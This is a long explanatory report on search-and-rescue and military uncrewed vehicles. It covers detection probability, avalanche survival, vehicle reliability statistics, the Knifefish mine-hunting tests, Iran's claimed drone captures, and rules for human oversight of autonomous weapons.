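A track that crosses the area at random will sometimes cover the same ground twice. If the track is cut into n short pieces and these are scattered at random, each piece covers a fraction C ÷ n of the area, so the chance that all of them miss the person is (1 − C ÷ n)ⁿ. As n grows, this chance approaches exp(−C).

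probability of detection = 1 − exp(−C) = 1 − exp(−0.432) ≈ 35%

Additional vehicles raise the probability, but each adds less than the one before:

| Vehicles | Coverage | Random search | Perfect sensor on tracks that never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 35% | 43% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 58% | 86% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 73% | 100% |

A well-planned search usually falls between the last two columns. A robot that navigates accurately can get closer to the ideal because it leaves fewer gaps and repeats less ground. The random formula can still overestimate the chance of finding the person if the sweep width was measured in clear air but the search takes place in smoke, or if the person lies where the sensor can't detect them.

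Planners also have to account for the chance that the person is outside the search area. If there is a 60% chance that the person is in the area, one vehicle's chance of finding them is 0.60 × 0.35, or 21%. With three vehicles, it is 44%.

The same arithmetic shows how much an unsuccessful search lowers the chance that the person is in the area. If three vehicles find nothing, that chance falls from 60% to about 29%, and it makes sense to look elsewhere. If a single vehicle finds nothing, it falls only to about 49%. Likewise, if a snake robot's pictures show no one, the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the void its camera could see.

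### How long can the person wait?

At 9 km/h, the vehicle in the example needs 12 hours to cover its 108 km. Three vehicles can reach a 73% chance of detection in that time, which would take one vehicle 36 hours.

A person in near-freezing water can't wait that long. By the Canadian physiologist Gordon Giesbrecht's rule of thumb, someone without a protective suit has about a minute to get their breathing under control, ten minutes of useful movement, and an hour before the cold makes them unconscious. One of these vehicles would have a 3.5% chance of finding the person within that hour, and three would have a 10% chance.

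A faster vehicle or better information about where to search helps more than a few extra slow vehicles. An aircraft with the same sweep width, flying at 108 km/h, could finish the whole track in an hour. If a radio beacon narrows the search to 4 km², one slow vehicle would have a 59% chance of success in the same time.

A rescue in Saskatchewan, Canada, depended on this kind of information. One night in May 2013, with the temperature near freezing, a driver wandered away from a crash. A helicopter crew with night-vision equipment searched but could not find him. He then phoned for help, which gave police a position, and they sent a small drone with a thermal camera. The drone found him, and rescuers walked to him. It probably saved a lot of time, but without the phone call its operator might have searched the wrong fields.

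Drones can also confirm that someone is alive in a place that climbers need hours to reach. In July 2018 the Scottish climber Rick Allen was missing on Broad Peak in Pakistan and feared dead. A Polish expedition's drone found him high on the mountain, so climbers had a reason to risk going up and knew where to head. They still had to make a dangerous climb to help him down.

An avalanche leaves even less time than cold water. *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020* (Rauch, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,643 people whose head and chest were under the snow. Their estimated probability of survival was 91% after 10 minutes, 76% after 15 and 31% after 30. Companions took a median of 10 minutes to get someone out, and organised rescue teams took 90. About 75% of people dug out by companions survived, compared with 23% of those dug out by organised teams.

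Speed explains much of that gap, but companions also dealt with shallower burials, at a median depth of 55 cm rather than 100 cm. The survival estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for survival at 30 minutes runs from 11% to 51%, and burial time was estimated in 15% of cases.

A drone that comes with an organised team will usually reach an avalanche after the period when most deaths occur. *Emergency care for avalanche buried patients* describes an older Swiss survival curve that drops steeply until about 35 minutes after burial, then stays nearly level until about 90. If that shape is right, shortening a burial from 20 minutes to ten would save many more lives than shortening one from 80 to 60.

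A drone is therefore best stationed near the slope before an avalanche happens. It could carry a receiver for the radio beacons that many skiers wear and guide people to the signal, but somebody would still have to dig. Companions with their own receivers and shovels should start searching at once, because unpacking a drone first could use up the minutes when their help is most effective.

### Rescue in deep water

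Deep-water rescue depends on machines far more than mountain rescue does, because companions can't help at the bottom of the sea. On 18 June 2023 the submersible *Titan* lost contact with its support ship while diving to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. Five people were aboard, with a reported 96 hours of oxygen. Aircraft dropped sonobuoys to listen for them, and ships carrying remotely operated vehicles headed for the site.

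On 22 June an ROV called *Odysseus* reached the seabed, and the US Coast Guard announced the same day that the ROV had found wreckage about 500 metres from the *Titanic*'s bow. The *Titan* had imploded on the way down. US Navy sensors had picked up a sound consistent with an implosion on the first day, but the evidence wasn't certain enough to call off the search for survivors.

Finding suitable equipment and moving it to a remote part of the Atlantic took most of the four days. Once the ROV reached the bottom, it quickly showed what had happened to the *Titan*, and nobody else had to dive. It couldn't have saved the crew. Even if the *Titan* had been intact, nobody could have opened it at that depth, and an ROV would have had to attach a line so that a winch could haul the vessel to the surface.

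In August 2005 an ROV freed seven men trapped in a small Russian submarine, the *AS-28*, which had become stuck in cables and fishing nets about 190 metres down off Kamchatka. Britain flew in the ROV, called Scorpio, and its operators cut the submarine loose. It floated to the surface after about three days under water, and all seven men survived. This was the closest a robot came to extracting people, and it worked partly because the submarine could still carry its crew up.

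Rescuing people from a submarine that can't surface is more complicated. An ROV can find the hatch, clear away wreckage and deliver supplies. A rescue vehicle then has to form a watertight seal over the hatch so that the crew can climb in. The US Navy's rescue module, *Falcon*, is a partial replacement for the crewed vehicle that the Navy chose after the loss of the *Thresher*. Operators control it through a cable from the safety of a ship, but two attendants still face the danger of riding inside to help the survivors, up to 16 at a time.

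### What the surroundings do to the machine

Ice, smoke and pressure can disable a rescue robot as well as endanger the people it is looking for. Lithium-ion batteries deliver less energy in the cold because the chemical reactions inside them slow down and their resistance rises. The voltage falls sooner under load, so a drone may have to land with part of its charge unused. Charging a battery below freezing can also damage it permanently. Crews can keep spares warm in a vehicle or inside their clothes, though this is less practical on a long mountain search.

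Altitude makes the energy problem worse. At 8,000 metres the air is less than half as dense as at sea level, so the propellers have to spin faster to hold the drone up. Ice on the blades spoils their shape and reduces lift. Under water, ice overhead can stop a vehicle from surfacing, and some have been lost this way.

Smoke and dust scatter visible light and laser pulses, so software may mistake a cloud for a wall. Thermal cameras see through smoke better because they use longer wavelengths, but steam or thick dust can block their view, and a hot background can hide a person. Lichtenfeld and colleagues point out that burnt and deformed objects rarely appear in the images used to train recognition software, so it would probably recognise them less reliably.

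Radio links are vulnerable for similar physical reasons. Steel and concrete weaken the signal, and the robot usually has to go behind a lot of both. Cables and relay robots can help, as they do in Ukraine.

Pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every ten metres of depth. At the wreck of the *Titanic*, the water presses on each square centimetre with the weight of nearly 400 kg. Engineers protect electronics with thick housings or put them in oil-filled compartments, where the pressure inside matches the water outside. An ROV gets its power and video link through a cable, so battery life doesn't limit it, but a ship has to stay in position above. At half a metre per second, the vehicle takes about two hours to descend to the *Titanic*'s depth.

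### From the test course to the street

Robots do much better in competitions than one might expect from the deployments. In *SPARC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe RoboCup Rescue, where 23 teams competed in South Korea in 2026. The robots cross gravel, climb stairs, open doors and explore a maze, on ten courses based partly on standard tests for emergency robots. The winning team used a commercial robot with wheels on its four legs. It weighs 52 kg and can run for about an hour and a half with a 25 kg load.

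The clearest results for autonomy come from a related contest earlier in the year, where a similar robot drove itself. It succeeded in every trial on flat courses, taking about three minutes for a round trip. On courses with tilted sections, it completed seven of ten trials, not counting those on a course with rotating ramps, and took four to five minutes. With only ten trials, the true success rate on tilted courses could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

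Those results show progress in crossing rough ground without a driver. But many of the courses measure only 2.4 by 4.8 metres, with a guaranteed gap at least 90 cm wide, and they don't expose the robots to acid that damages seals. A navigation score also doesn't measure problems like the German team's missing Wi-Fi link.

RoboCup's organisers are developing a competition in which every team uses the same model of robot, so that differences in the results come mainly from the software. The scoring will favour autonomy but give some points for remote control. In one proposed task, two robots would carry wooden blocks and build temporary supports, as hundreds of people did on a larger scale to reach Gil.

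*PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) simulates teams of robots that search a burning area and guide victims to an exit. Assigning tasks centrally helped the robots complete the search, but more exploration did not necessarily lead to more rescues. Stricter collision avoidance made it harder to finish searching. The simulated task is easier than a real one because the robots always know their own position and detect every victim in view, and all victims are assumed to be able to walk. In rubble, robots would probably rescue a smaller share of the people they find.

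For *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) held 90-minute focus groups with eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia. They asked the officers how they search for missing people now and how they would use robots, for example three ground robots in a residential area. Three researchers attended each session and took notes instead of recording it, to protect confidentiality.

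The main obstacle was that commanders often couldn't find enough people to search several places at once. They also had to keep scattered teams informed while the plan changed, and adjust general rules to each missing person's habits. One officer estimated that searchers eventually find about half of missing older people on or near a pavement, but a child may head for water and an autistic person may go round a few familiar places. Searchers got tired and became more likely to miss someone, and they sometimes had to search the same ground again because the missing person was still moving.

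Zhou and colleagues conclude that robots could patrol pavements and the edges of ponds while officers interview relatives and coordinate the search. This is plausible because the work is repetitive and the ground is fairly easy. But the officers in the study were discussing robots they had seen in a presentation, which most departments don't have, and nobody tested whether the robots would find anyone. The study's eight participants, all from one state, also can't represent every police force.

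The researchers say the robots would have to be cheap, easy to maintain and able to recover from common faults, and that officers without technical training would have to be able to direct several at once. One lieutenant said that "even small reductions in workload matter" to an understaffed team. But if each of three robots needs its own operator, the team has three fewer people searching on foot, and the robots would have to cover more ground than those officers could have.

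## How often do these machines fail, and how is that measured?

The Virginia police officers wanted search robots that could recover from common faults. But a search can also fail when nothing on the robot breaks, for example if the robot drives the length of a pavement and its software misses the person sitting beside it.

### Four kinds of failure

A breakdown is a fault that needs repair. A mission fails if the vehicle doesn't do what its operators sent it to do. A loss is a vehicle that is destroyed or can't be recovered. A wrong report is a missed mine or person, or an alarm about something harmless.

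Any of these can happen without the others. TWZ's *Navy Cancels Nuclear Submarine Torpedo Tube-Launched And Recovered Underwater Drone* reports that Yellow Moray, a drone that the submarine USS *Delaware* launched in a Norwegian fjord, repeatedly failed to return to the torpedo tube. A support vessel picked it up, and technicians then found damage to a critical part, so the Navy had a breakdown and a failed recovery but still had its vehicle. The Ukrainian robot that drove 37 km on a damaged wheel had a breakdown but completed its mission. The American sonar that recorded nothing on several missions is more worrying, because nobody noticed at the time.

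| Failure | What to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Faults that need repair | Operating hours |
| Failed mission | Missions that did not achieve their purpose | Missions attempted |
| Lost vehicle | Vehicles destroyed or not recovered | Missions or distance, in similar conditions |
| Wrong report: miss | Mines or people the system did not report | All the mines or people who were there |
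| Wrong report: false alarm | Reports of something harmless | Area searched, or all reports |

One reliability figure can't cover lost vehicles, failed missions and missed targets, because each has a different denominator and improving one can worsen another. A vehicle that turns back at the first sign of trouble will be lost less often but fail more missions. Missed targets are the hardest to measure, since nobody knows how many mines a real minefield contained. Testers have to plant dummy mines and count how many the system finds.

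### From hours to missions

Engineers usually summarise breakdowns as the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. If ten vehicles run for 100 hours each and have ten failures between them, the MTBF is 100 hours.

The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, so that a vehicle is as likely to fail in its fiftieth hour as in its first. The chance of avoiding a failure then follows the same exponential as the chance of missing someone in a random search:

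chance of completing time t = exp(−t ÷ MTBF)

With an MTBF of 100 hours, a one-day mission usually succeeds and a 30-day mission almost never does:

24 hours: exp(−24 ÷ 100) ≈ 79%

30 days: exp(−720 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07%

A 90% chance of lasting 30 days would require an MTBF of 720 ÷ −ln(0.9), or about 6,800 hours. So equipment reliable enough for a day's mine hunting near a support ship could be too unreliable for a month of listening in the Atlantic. The word "mean" can also mislead a buyer, because under this model a vehicle has only a 37% chance of reaching its MTBF without a failure.

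To be 95% confident that the mean time between failures is at least 6,800 hours, a navy would need about 20,500 hours of operation without a failure. That is more than two years of continuous operation for one vehicle, or about 12 weeks for ten.

A constant failure rate is an approximation. New vehicles often have manufacturing faults, old ones wear out, and launch and recovery are riskier than cruising. If launch damages 5% of vehicles, the 79% chance of completing a day falls to 75%, and a higher MTBF at sea won't reduce that damage.

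Availability is a separate measure:

availability = uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime)

Uptime here includes the hours when a vehicle is idle but ready to start. A vehicle that averages 100 hours between failures and takes 25 hours to repair is available 80% of the time. One that averages 10 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair is available 91% of the time, but it has only a 9% chance of completing a 24-hour mission.

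The American sweep system had 29% availability, so it was often not ready to start. In its 2023 assessment, DOT&E judged the system's reliability and availability too low for sustained minesweeping. Reliability figures can also go out of date. DOT&E's latest report still cited evidence from 2016 of low reliability for the helicopter's laser and mine-destroying system.

### How to estimate losses when there are hardly any

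Autosub is a series of British AUVs that scientists have sent under polar ice. In February 2005 one of them, Autosub2, failed to return from under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. It had survived every earlier mission, so an estimate based only on its past losses would have put the risk of losing it at zero.

Statisticians usually estimate survival with the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients. It produces a curve that starts at 100% and drops at each loss. If 20 missions have reached 100 km and one vehicle disappears at that distance, the curve drops by a twentieth of its current value. A mission that ended safely at 60 km counts only up to 60 km, since nobody knows whether the vehicle would have survived farther. The method needs data on losses, which a research institute with one expensive vehicle hopes to avoid.

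Faults are much more common than losses. For Autosub3, the next vehicle, researchers compiled a list of 63 faults and incidents and asked a panel of AUV specialists how likely each one would have been to cause a loss. The specialists gave separate answers for open water, coastal water, sea ice and an ice shelf. Each fault then enters the survival curve as a fraction of a loss:

chance of surviving = product of (1 − p ÷ n) over all the faults up to that distance

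Here p is the panel's estimate of the probability that the fault would lead to a loss, and n is the number of missions that got at least that far. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Fault occurred after | Missions that got this far | Chance of loss in open water | Chance of loss under an ice shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 40 | 1% | 50% |
| 50 km | 20 | 2% | 30% |
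| 100 km | 10 | 5% | 80% |

open water: (1 − 0.01 ÷ 40) × (1 − 0.02 ÷ 20) × (1 − 0.05 ÷ 10) ≈ 99.4%

ice shelf: (1 − 0.50 ÷ 40) × (1 − 0.30 ÷ 20) × (1 − 0.80 ÷ 10) ≈ 89.5%

The vehicle and its faults are the same in both calculations, but the risk of losing it is about 17 times higher under the ice shelf.

Griffiths and Trembanis, who worked on an earlier version of this approach, reported two objections to it. The first was that one vehicle is too small a basis for statistics. They replied that a thorough fault history of a single vehicle still has value, which seems right if the aim is to predict what that vehicle will do next. The second objection, which is harder to answer, was that turning a fault into a probability of loss takes judgement. They admitted that this "may be rife with speculative interpretation", and in two early assessments Griffiths was the only judge.

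A panel's estimate depends less on one person's optimism, though experts who learned from the same few accidents may overlook the same risks. Their disagreement can show how uncertain an estimate is. Researchers later applied the method to two small REMUS-100 vehicles in California, with 186 missions between them, and published an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for each environment.

Field results are only a weak test of such estimates. In 2009, Autosub3 returned from all six of its missions under Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier. If the risk of loss had been 10.5% per mission, as in the invented example, the vehicle would have had a 51% chance of surviving all six. Six safe returns are statistically compatible with a risk as high as 39% per mission.

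Convening a panel of experts takes a long time, and its estimates apply only to the environment it discussed. Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss*, accept that analysis alone can't determine the risk. Their method starts with the panel's estimates and revises them for new conditions. This saves time, but the revised figure still depends on the original judgements and on how well the model represents the new conditions.

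Griffiths and Brito (2008), in *Predicting risk in missions under sea ice with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, propose deciding whether to go ahead with a mission by comparing the estimated risk with the risk the vehicle's owner will accept. An institute might reasonably accept a 10% risk for measurements it can't get any other way, but refuse the same risk on a practice run.

Gliders are cheaper and more numerous, so their operators can count losses more directly. If a fleet lost five gliders in 200 missions, the loss rate would be 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 5.7%. Operators can use this estimate for the next mission without a panel, provided that the mission resembles the previous 200.

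### Why ice is different

A glider in the open ocean surfaces regularly to get a satellite fix and contact its operators. If something fails, it can usually float up and wait for a ship. Under ice, it can't do any of this, because floating up leaves it pressed against the underside of the ice. A fault that would cause an afternoon's delay in open water can therefore lead to the loss of the vehicle.

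A vehicle built for open water may not detect icebergs, so safe trips across the open ocean don't show whether it can avoid them. *A New Concept for an Obstacle Avoidance System* (2017) discusses a plan to send a Slocum, a common type of glider, into the ice-covered Jakobshavn fjord in Greenland. The glider's only protection against collisions was a single sonar beam for measuring its height above the seabed. This was inadequate among icebergs of unknown shape and size, so the proposal adds a new system for avoiding obstacles.

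Even in the same polar sea, a record from one year may not be a reliable guide to another. *Long-Range Route-planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Polar Oceans* (2021) tested routes in the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, in simulation. The researchers planned each route using one year's monthly ice data, then tested it against daily ice data from that year and four others. They counted "risk days", on which the vehicle met ice above a 12% threshold. When the planning year had less ice than the others, the vehicle had more risk days on average. One simulated vehicle travelled at 1 km/h, so a 1,000 km trip would take about six weeks, long enough for the ice to change considerably.

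### The Knifefish test

Mine-hunting software can have the same difficulty with unfamiliar water. One example is the software used with the American Knifefish, an AUV that searches shallow water for mines, including buried ones. After the crew recovers the vehicle, this machine-learning software helps them pick out possible mines from the sonar data.

The Pentagon had cancelled an earlier mine-hunting system because its underwater vehicle was so unreliable, and the US Navy expected Knifefish to be its permanent solution, according to Defense Daily's *Navy to Use Unmanned Boat, Knifefish UUV*. But in November 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general urged the Navy to reassess the Knifefish programme or even cancel it. After nearly five years of development, Knifefish had not shown that it could meet its main requirements for detecting and identifying mines, according to Defense Daily's *Navy's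 Knifefish UUV Draws Inspector General Criticism*.

In May 2019 trained Navy operators ran 12 missions with the Knifefish underwater vehicle near the entrance to Boston harbour, six in each of two areas, against imitation foreign mines. DOT&E's *Knifefish UUV* concluded that the system needed further development to be effective and suitable for its job. The vehicle exceeded the Navy's threshold for availability but fell short of its threshold for reliability. Hardware failures ended two sorties early, and other faults delayed the analysis afterwards.

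Two missions used an extra vehicle, which suggests 14 sorties in all. Two failures in 14 sorties is a rate of 14%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 43%. The test revealed a problem but was far too small to measure the failure rate well.

The mine-hunting results had more serious limits. The two test areas resembled those where the developers had trained and tuned the software, and the test used a few types of mine that the developers had also used. DOT&E therefore couldn't judge how well Knifefish would work in new surroundings or against other mines. The test also provided no data on whether the system could distinguish mines from harmless objects that looked like them.

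More missions at the same two sites would not have solved this problem. If a system found all 20 dummy mines in a test, one could be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of such mines in similar water. Finding another 200 would raise that figure to nearly 99%, but neither result would predict its performance on a rocky seabed in the Gulf. For predicting performance in new places, the Boston test had a sample of two sites, both already rather familiar. Knifefish might have done well elsewhere, but the Navy had no evidence from this test that it would.

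The Navy's programme managers nevertheless cleared Knifefish for low-rate production in August 2019, three months after the test and before DOT&E had finished its full report, according to NAVSEA's *US Navy's Knifefish UUV Program Achieves Milestone C* (2019). The manufacturer, General Dynamics, later received a $72.8 million contract to upgrade all ten vehicles, according to Shephard Media's *USN awards Knifefish retrofit to General Dynamics*. The upgrade was meant to let them dive deeper, cope with more complex surroundings and locate objects more precisely, which addressed at least some of the questions the test had left unanswered.

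Navy Times' *US Navy declares its mine countermeasures suite ready for operations* (2023) reported that the Navy would pause buying Knifefish while it sought improvements. The Navy had included the original version in tests of the wider mine package to check that sailors could launch, operate and recover it alongside the other systems. That check doesn't show that Knifefish can find mines.

DOT&E reported that the Navy still planned in fiscal 2023 to add the upgraded Knifefish to the package, but removed it in fiscal 2024. HigherGov's *Small and Medium Unmanned Undersea Vehicles*, a summary of the Navy's fiscal 2026 budget request, describes continuing upgrades and a search for new technology to close the remaining gaps. But Knifefish was not part of the package when the Navy retired its old minehunters from Bahrain.

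### The vehicles Iran said it had captured

In September 2026 Iran announced that it had captured two American underwater vehicles in the Strait of Hormuz. The United States acknowledged a malfunction in the first case and denied the second.

On 8 September the Revolutionary Guards said they had "trapped" a modern uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre AUV made by Anduril. A Pentagon spokesperson said that an underwater drone surveying regional waters had "malfunctioned more than a day ago". *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) notes that the Pentagon did not address Iran's claims and that Reuters could not verify them.

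The evidence that Iran had the vehicle is strong. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* reports that Iranian television showed close-ups of its sensors and fittings, and that its shape and hull lettering suggested a Dive-LD. The American statement also supports the timing. *US admits underwater drone loss as Iran claims seizure* (Singsit, 2026) treats that statement as confirmation that the United States had lost a vehicle.

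How Iran got the vehicle is much less clear. The Guards may have trapped it while it was working or picked it up while it was drifting after a fault. If the American account is right, the vehicle broke down and was lost because Iran reached it first. The Pentagon didn't explain what had failed, and its statement doesn't rule out Iranian interference as the cause.

The two governments also disagreed about how valuable the vehicle was. PressTV's *IRGC Navy seizes cutting-edge US unmanned submersible in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported the Guards' claim that it contained some of the world's latest technology and had reached the American military in 2025. The Pentagon called it an older model that had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. An older model delivered in 2025 would fit both accounts, though both sides had reasons to distort the facts. An analyst quoted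 by Barrett (2026), in *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*, thought the vehicle could help the Guards improve their own designs. Iran's foreign ministry called it legitimate "spoils of war", according to Times of Oman's *Iran claims US submarine was 'captured', not 'confiscated'* (2026).

On 27 September the Guards claimed a second capture, of a REMUS 600, the American model described earlier. PressTV's *IRGC captures second US underwater drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) attributed the capture to an operation that combined intelligence and electronic warfare. A Guards spokesman called the vehicle a Mk 18 Mod 2 Kingfish and "an intelligence windfall", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US denies IRGC claim of captured American submarine in Hormuz 'hunting ground'*. The Kingfish is the US Navy's version of the REMUS 600.

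Captain Tim Hawkins of CENTCOM called the claim "clearly desperate" and said the United States had "positive control of all of our operational drone assets", as quoted in Webindia123's *"Clearly desperate": US military refutes Iran's claim of seizing underwater drone* (2026). "Operational" might not include a vehicle that had already failed, but this was a much firmer denial than the Pentagon gave in the first case. The second capture remains unconfirmed.

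Iran's record gives some support to each side. In 2022 its forces seized American Saildrones, a type of uncrewed surface vessel, at least twice and later released them. But in the days after the Dive-LD incident, Iran circulated a video that supposedly showed a burning Saildrone, and an American official told Barrett that all the Saildrones were accounted for and working.

One confirmed loss in September can't be converted into a loss rate, because the Navy hasn't said how many missions its vehicles made. One loss in 1,000 missions would be very good for a war zone, but one in ten would be alarming. Reliability tests at home wouldn't establish the loss rate either, because a vehicle with an excellent MTBF can still get caught. Similarly, the 53% of robots that the enemy hit in the Finnish simulation might have run for months without a breakdown.

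### What would help

Engineers can duplicate the parts most likely to fail. If a navigation unit has a 10% chance of failing during a mission, two independent units have a 1% chance of both failing. But suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both units, such as a leak or a software error:

chance of losing both ≈ 0.01 + 0.09² ≈ 1.8%

The duplicate still prevents most failures, but more than half of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, and a third identical unit would barely reduce that part. Technicians also have twice as many units to repair, so there are more breakdowns even though fewer missions fail. Small vehicles may not have the space or power for a duplicate.

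Instead of making each vehicle more reliable, a navy can send more vehicles than it needs. Suppose a survey succeeds only if at least four vehicles finish, and each has a 79% chance of finishing. Sending four gives the survey a 39% chance of success, and sending six raises that to 89%.

The Pentagon plans to use money from a 2025 spending law to expand production of underwater vehicles and shift away from the extra-large Orca, according to Defense Daily's *Spending Plan Outlines How Navy Seeks To Expand UUV Production*. The Navy's contract for a small vehicle called Lionfish could cover up to 200 of them and exceed $347 million (Fabey, 2025, *Navy League 2025*). If the Navy buys all 200, each would cost about $1.7 million, compared with a reported $2.5 million for a Dive-LD. A navy can afford to lose a few at that price, but not to treat them as disposable.

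Using more vehicles doesn't help much against wrong reports, because six vehicles with the same software may all miss the same unfamiliar mine. A larger fleet also gives a nearby enemy more chances to capture a vehicle.

Self-checks let a vehicle respond to a fault before it causes an accident. *ReSonAte* (2021) describes software that continually estimates the risk of an accident from the vehicle's condition and surroundings. The researchers tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline while avoiding rocks and plants. If one of its six thrusters weakened, the vehicle could shift work to the others, return home or surface.

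Even a much simpler check could be valuable. Software should be able to tell the crew when a sonar has recorded nothing for ten minutes, before they spend four hours on a useless mission. But a check that is too sensitive causes failures too. If it wrongly ends a mission every 100 hours on average, it will ruin as many one-day missions as hardware with an MTBF of 100 hours.

When a check finds a serious fault, the vehicle needs a safe default action, which depends on where it is. Surfacing makes sense in friendly open water. Under an ice shelf, the vehicle should generally try to leave by the route it came in on, since that route was passable before. Near a hostile coast, the enemy might capture a vehicle that surfaces, so it may be better to settle on the seabed or head for a quieter area, and to erase sensitive data if capture looks likely. A vehicle that has lost power or can't determine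 its position may not be able to do any of this. Planners have to choose the default for each part of the route before launch, and accept that a vehicle on the seabed is also harder for its own side to recover.

Planners can check a plan for weak points before the vehicle leaves. *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues, 2024) explains that planning software simplifies the world to work quickly, so the plan that looks best may be unreliable. The paper's method generates several plans, runs each in a more detailed simulation and picks the one that performs best. It should catch a plan that leaves too little battery for a strong current, but only if the simulation includes strong currents.

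Tests in new places can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. DOT&E recommended that the Navy test Knifefish in environments where nobody had yet assessed it. A navy could also keep some test sites and mine types secret from the developers, so that nobody can tune the software to them. With a budget for 12 missions, the Navy would learn more about wartime performance from two missions at each of six unfamiliar sites than from six at each of two familiar ones. The average score would probably be lower, and the Navy would find out where it still needed to send divers.

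## Who is responsible when no person is present?

A supervisor can't approve each action of a vehicle that is out of contact. Underwater acoustic messages are slow, and a ground robot whose radio is jammed may get no reply. So the planners who choose the vehicle's default actions before launch make some of the supervisor's decisions in advance, without knowing exactly what the vehicle will encounter.

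### Oversight without contact

Planners can limit where a vehicle goes, how long it stays and which of its tools will work. These limits depend on how accurately the vehicle can determine its position. If its position may be off by 500 metres, it can cross a border without detecting it, so the programmed boundary has to lie at least that far inside the real one.

They can also set conditions for aborting, such as a low battery, conflicting readings from two sensors or an hour without contact. Each condition needs an action, and the best action can change during a trip.

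People ashore learn from scheduled reports that the vehicle is still working. If a vehicle that travels at 5 knots reports every six hours and misses a report, it could be anywhere within 56 km of its last known position, an area of about 9,700 square kilometres. With hourly reports, the area would be about 270 square kilometres, but the vehicle would surface six times as often, which would make it easier for an enemy to find.

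After a mission, people can use the recorded data to judge whether the vehicle's limits were sensible and to find out who set them. The record is most useful if it includes the software version and the orders as well as the sensor readings.

Finally, a person can keep the right to confirm any act with serious consequences, such as firing a charge. If the vehicle has no communication link to that person, it has to wait, go somewhere it can communicate, or not carry out the act.

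How well all this works depends largely on how much harm a delay would do. Suppose an AUV finds an unfamiliar object beside a seabed cable. It might be a mine, a listening device or an oil drum. The vehicle can photograph it from several angles, record its position and move on, and a person can decide the next day whether to send a Defender or a diver. Objects on the seabed usually stay put, so it makes sense to forbid the vehicle to touch anything. The rule could still turn out badly if the object were a charge with a timer.

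The loss of a mothership, the ship that controls uncrewed vessels, is a harder case. In October 2026, the US Navy deployed a carrier strike group with an uncrewed surface vessel for the first time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* is about what would happen to such vessels if an enemy sank their mothership. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, many of today's machines would drift or crash. More capable ones could switch off their weapons and sail to a meeting point, where another ship would take control.

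That is a safe default, but it lets an enemy disarm a whole group of vessels by sinking or jamming one ship. If a navy wants the vessels to keep fighting, an officer has to authorise it beforehand, without knowing which other ships will be nearby when that ship is lost or jammed. The orders should at least specify which officer takes over and when the authority to use force expires. Otherwise a commander might take over vessels without knowing their last orders.

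If a robot carrying a wounded soldier loses its link to its operator, the soldier may die whether the robot waits or moves. It could park under cover until the link returns, continue towards the medics, or go back to the soldiers who loaded it. Planners might choose to have it continue if the route was clear on the way out, but a Russian drone could have landed beside the route since then. The wounded soldier is present and, if conscious, could press a button to stop the robot or send it on. But he may be confused from blood loss and unable to see the road, so it would be unfair to hold him responsible for the choice.

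### The rules for weapons

The main American policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input before continuing, so a weapon that is out of contact must stop.

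Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those in the approved version. If such a rule had applied to Knifefish, someone would have had to consider whether conditions in Boston harbour were similar enough to those in the Gulf.

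But Knifefish carries no weapon, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms. It therefore also excludes a glider that listens for submarines, even if the glider's report leads an aircraft to drop a torpedo. The directive excludes mines too, as well as munitions that an operator guides by wire, which probably include the Archerfish.

The attack itself is still subject to the law of war. Whoever plans or orders it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. In the listening network with the loose threshold, only about one report in twelve was right, so a commander who attacked based on one such report would usually be attacking something other than a submarine. The fact that the glider was unarmed or that its software reported high confidence would be no defence.

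The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI make personnel responsible for its development, deployment and use, and require testing within well-defined uses. They are weaker than a requirement for senior approval, and the Pentagon doesn't always follow them closely. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office that found gaps in weapons and other projects.

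CSIS wants the directive to cover the software that selects targets as well as the machine that strikes them. This would close a gap, since a command system can assign a target to a drone that does not select targets itself. But CSIS describes the change in two ways that would have different effects. The first would cover any agent able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would leave out a glider that only reports. The second would cover any agent whose actions can lead to destruction, which would include the glider and perhaps the software that forecasts the currents. A narrower rule might work better, such as one covering software whose output identifies a particular object as a target.

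The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In July, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that people still couldn't agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

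The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed". Nobody can do that in real time for a submerged vehicle on a long patrol. Such a vehicle can meet the requirement only if "as needed" allows for delay, or if limits programmed before launch count as control.

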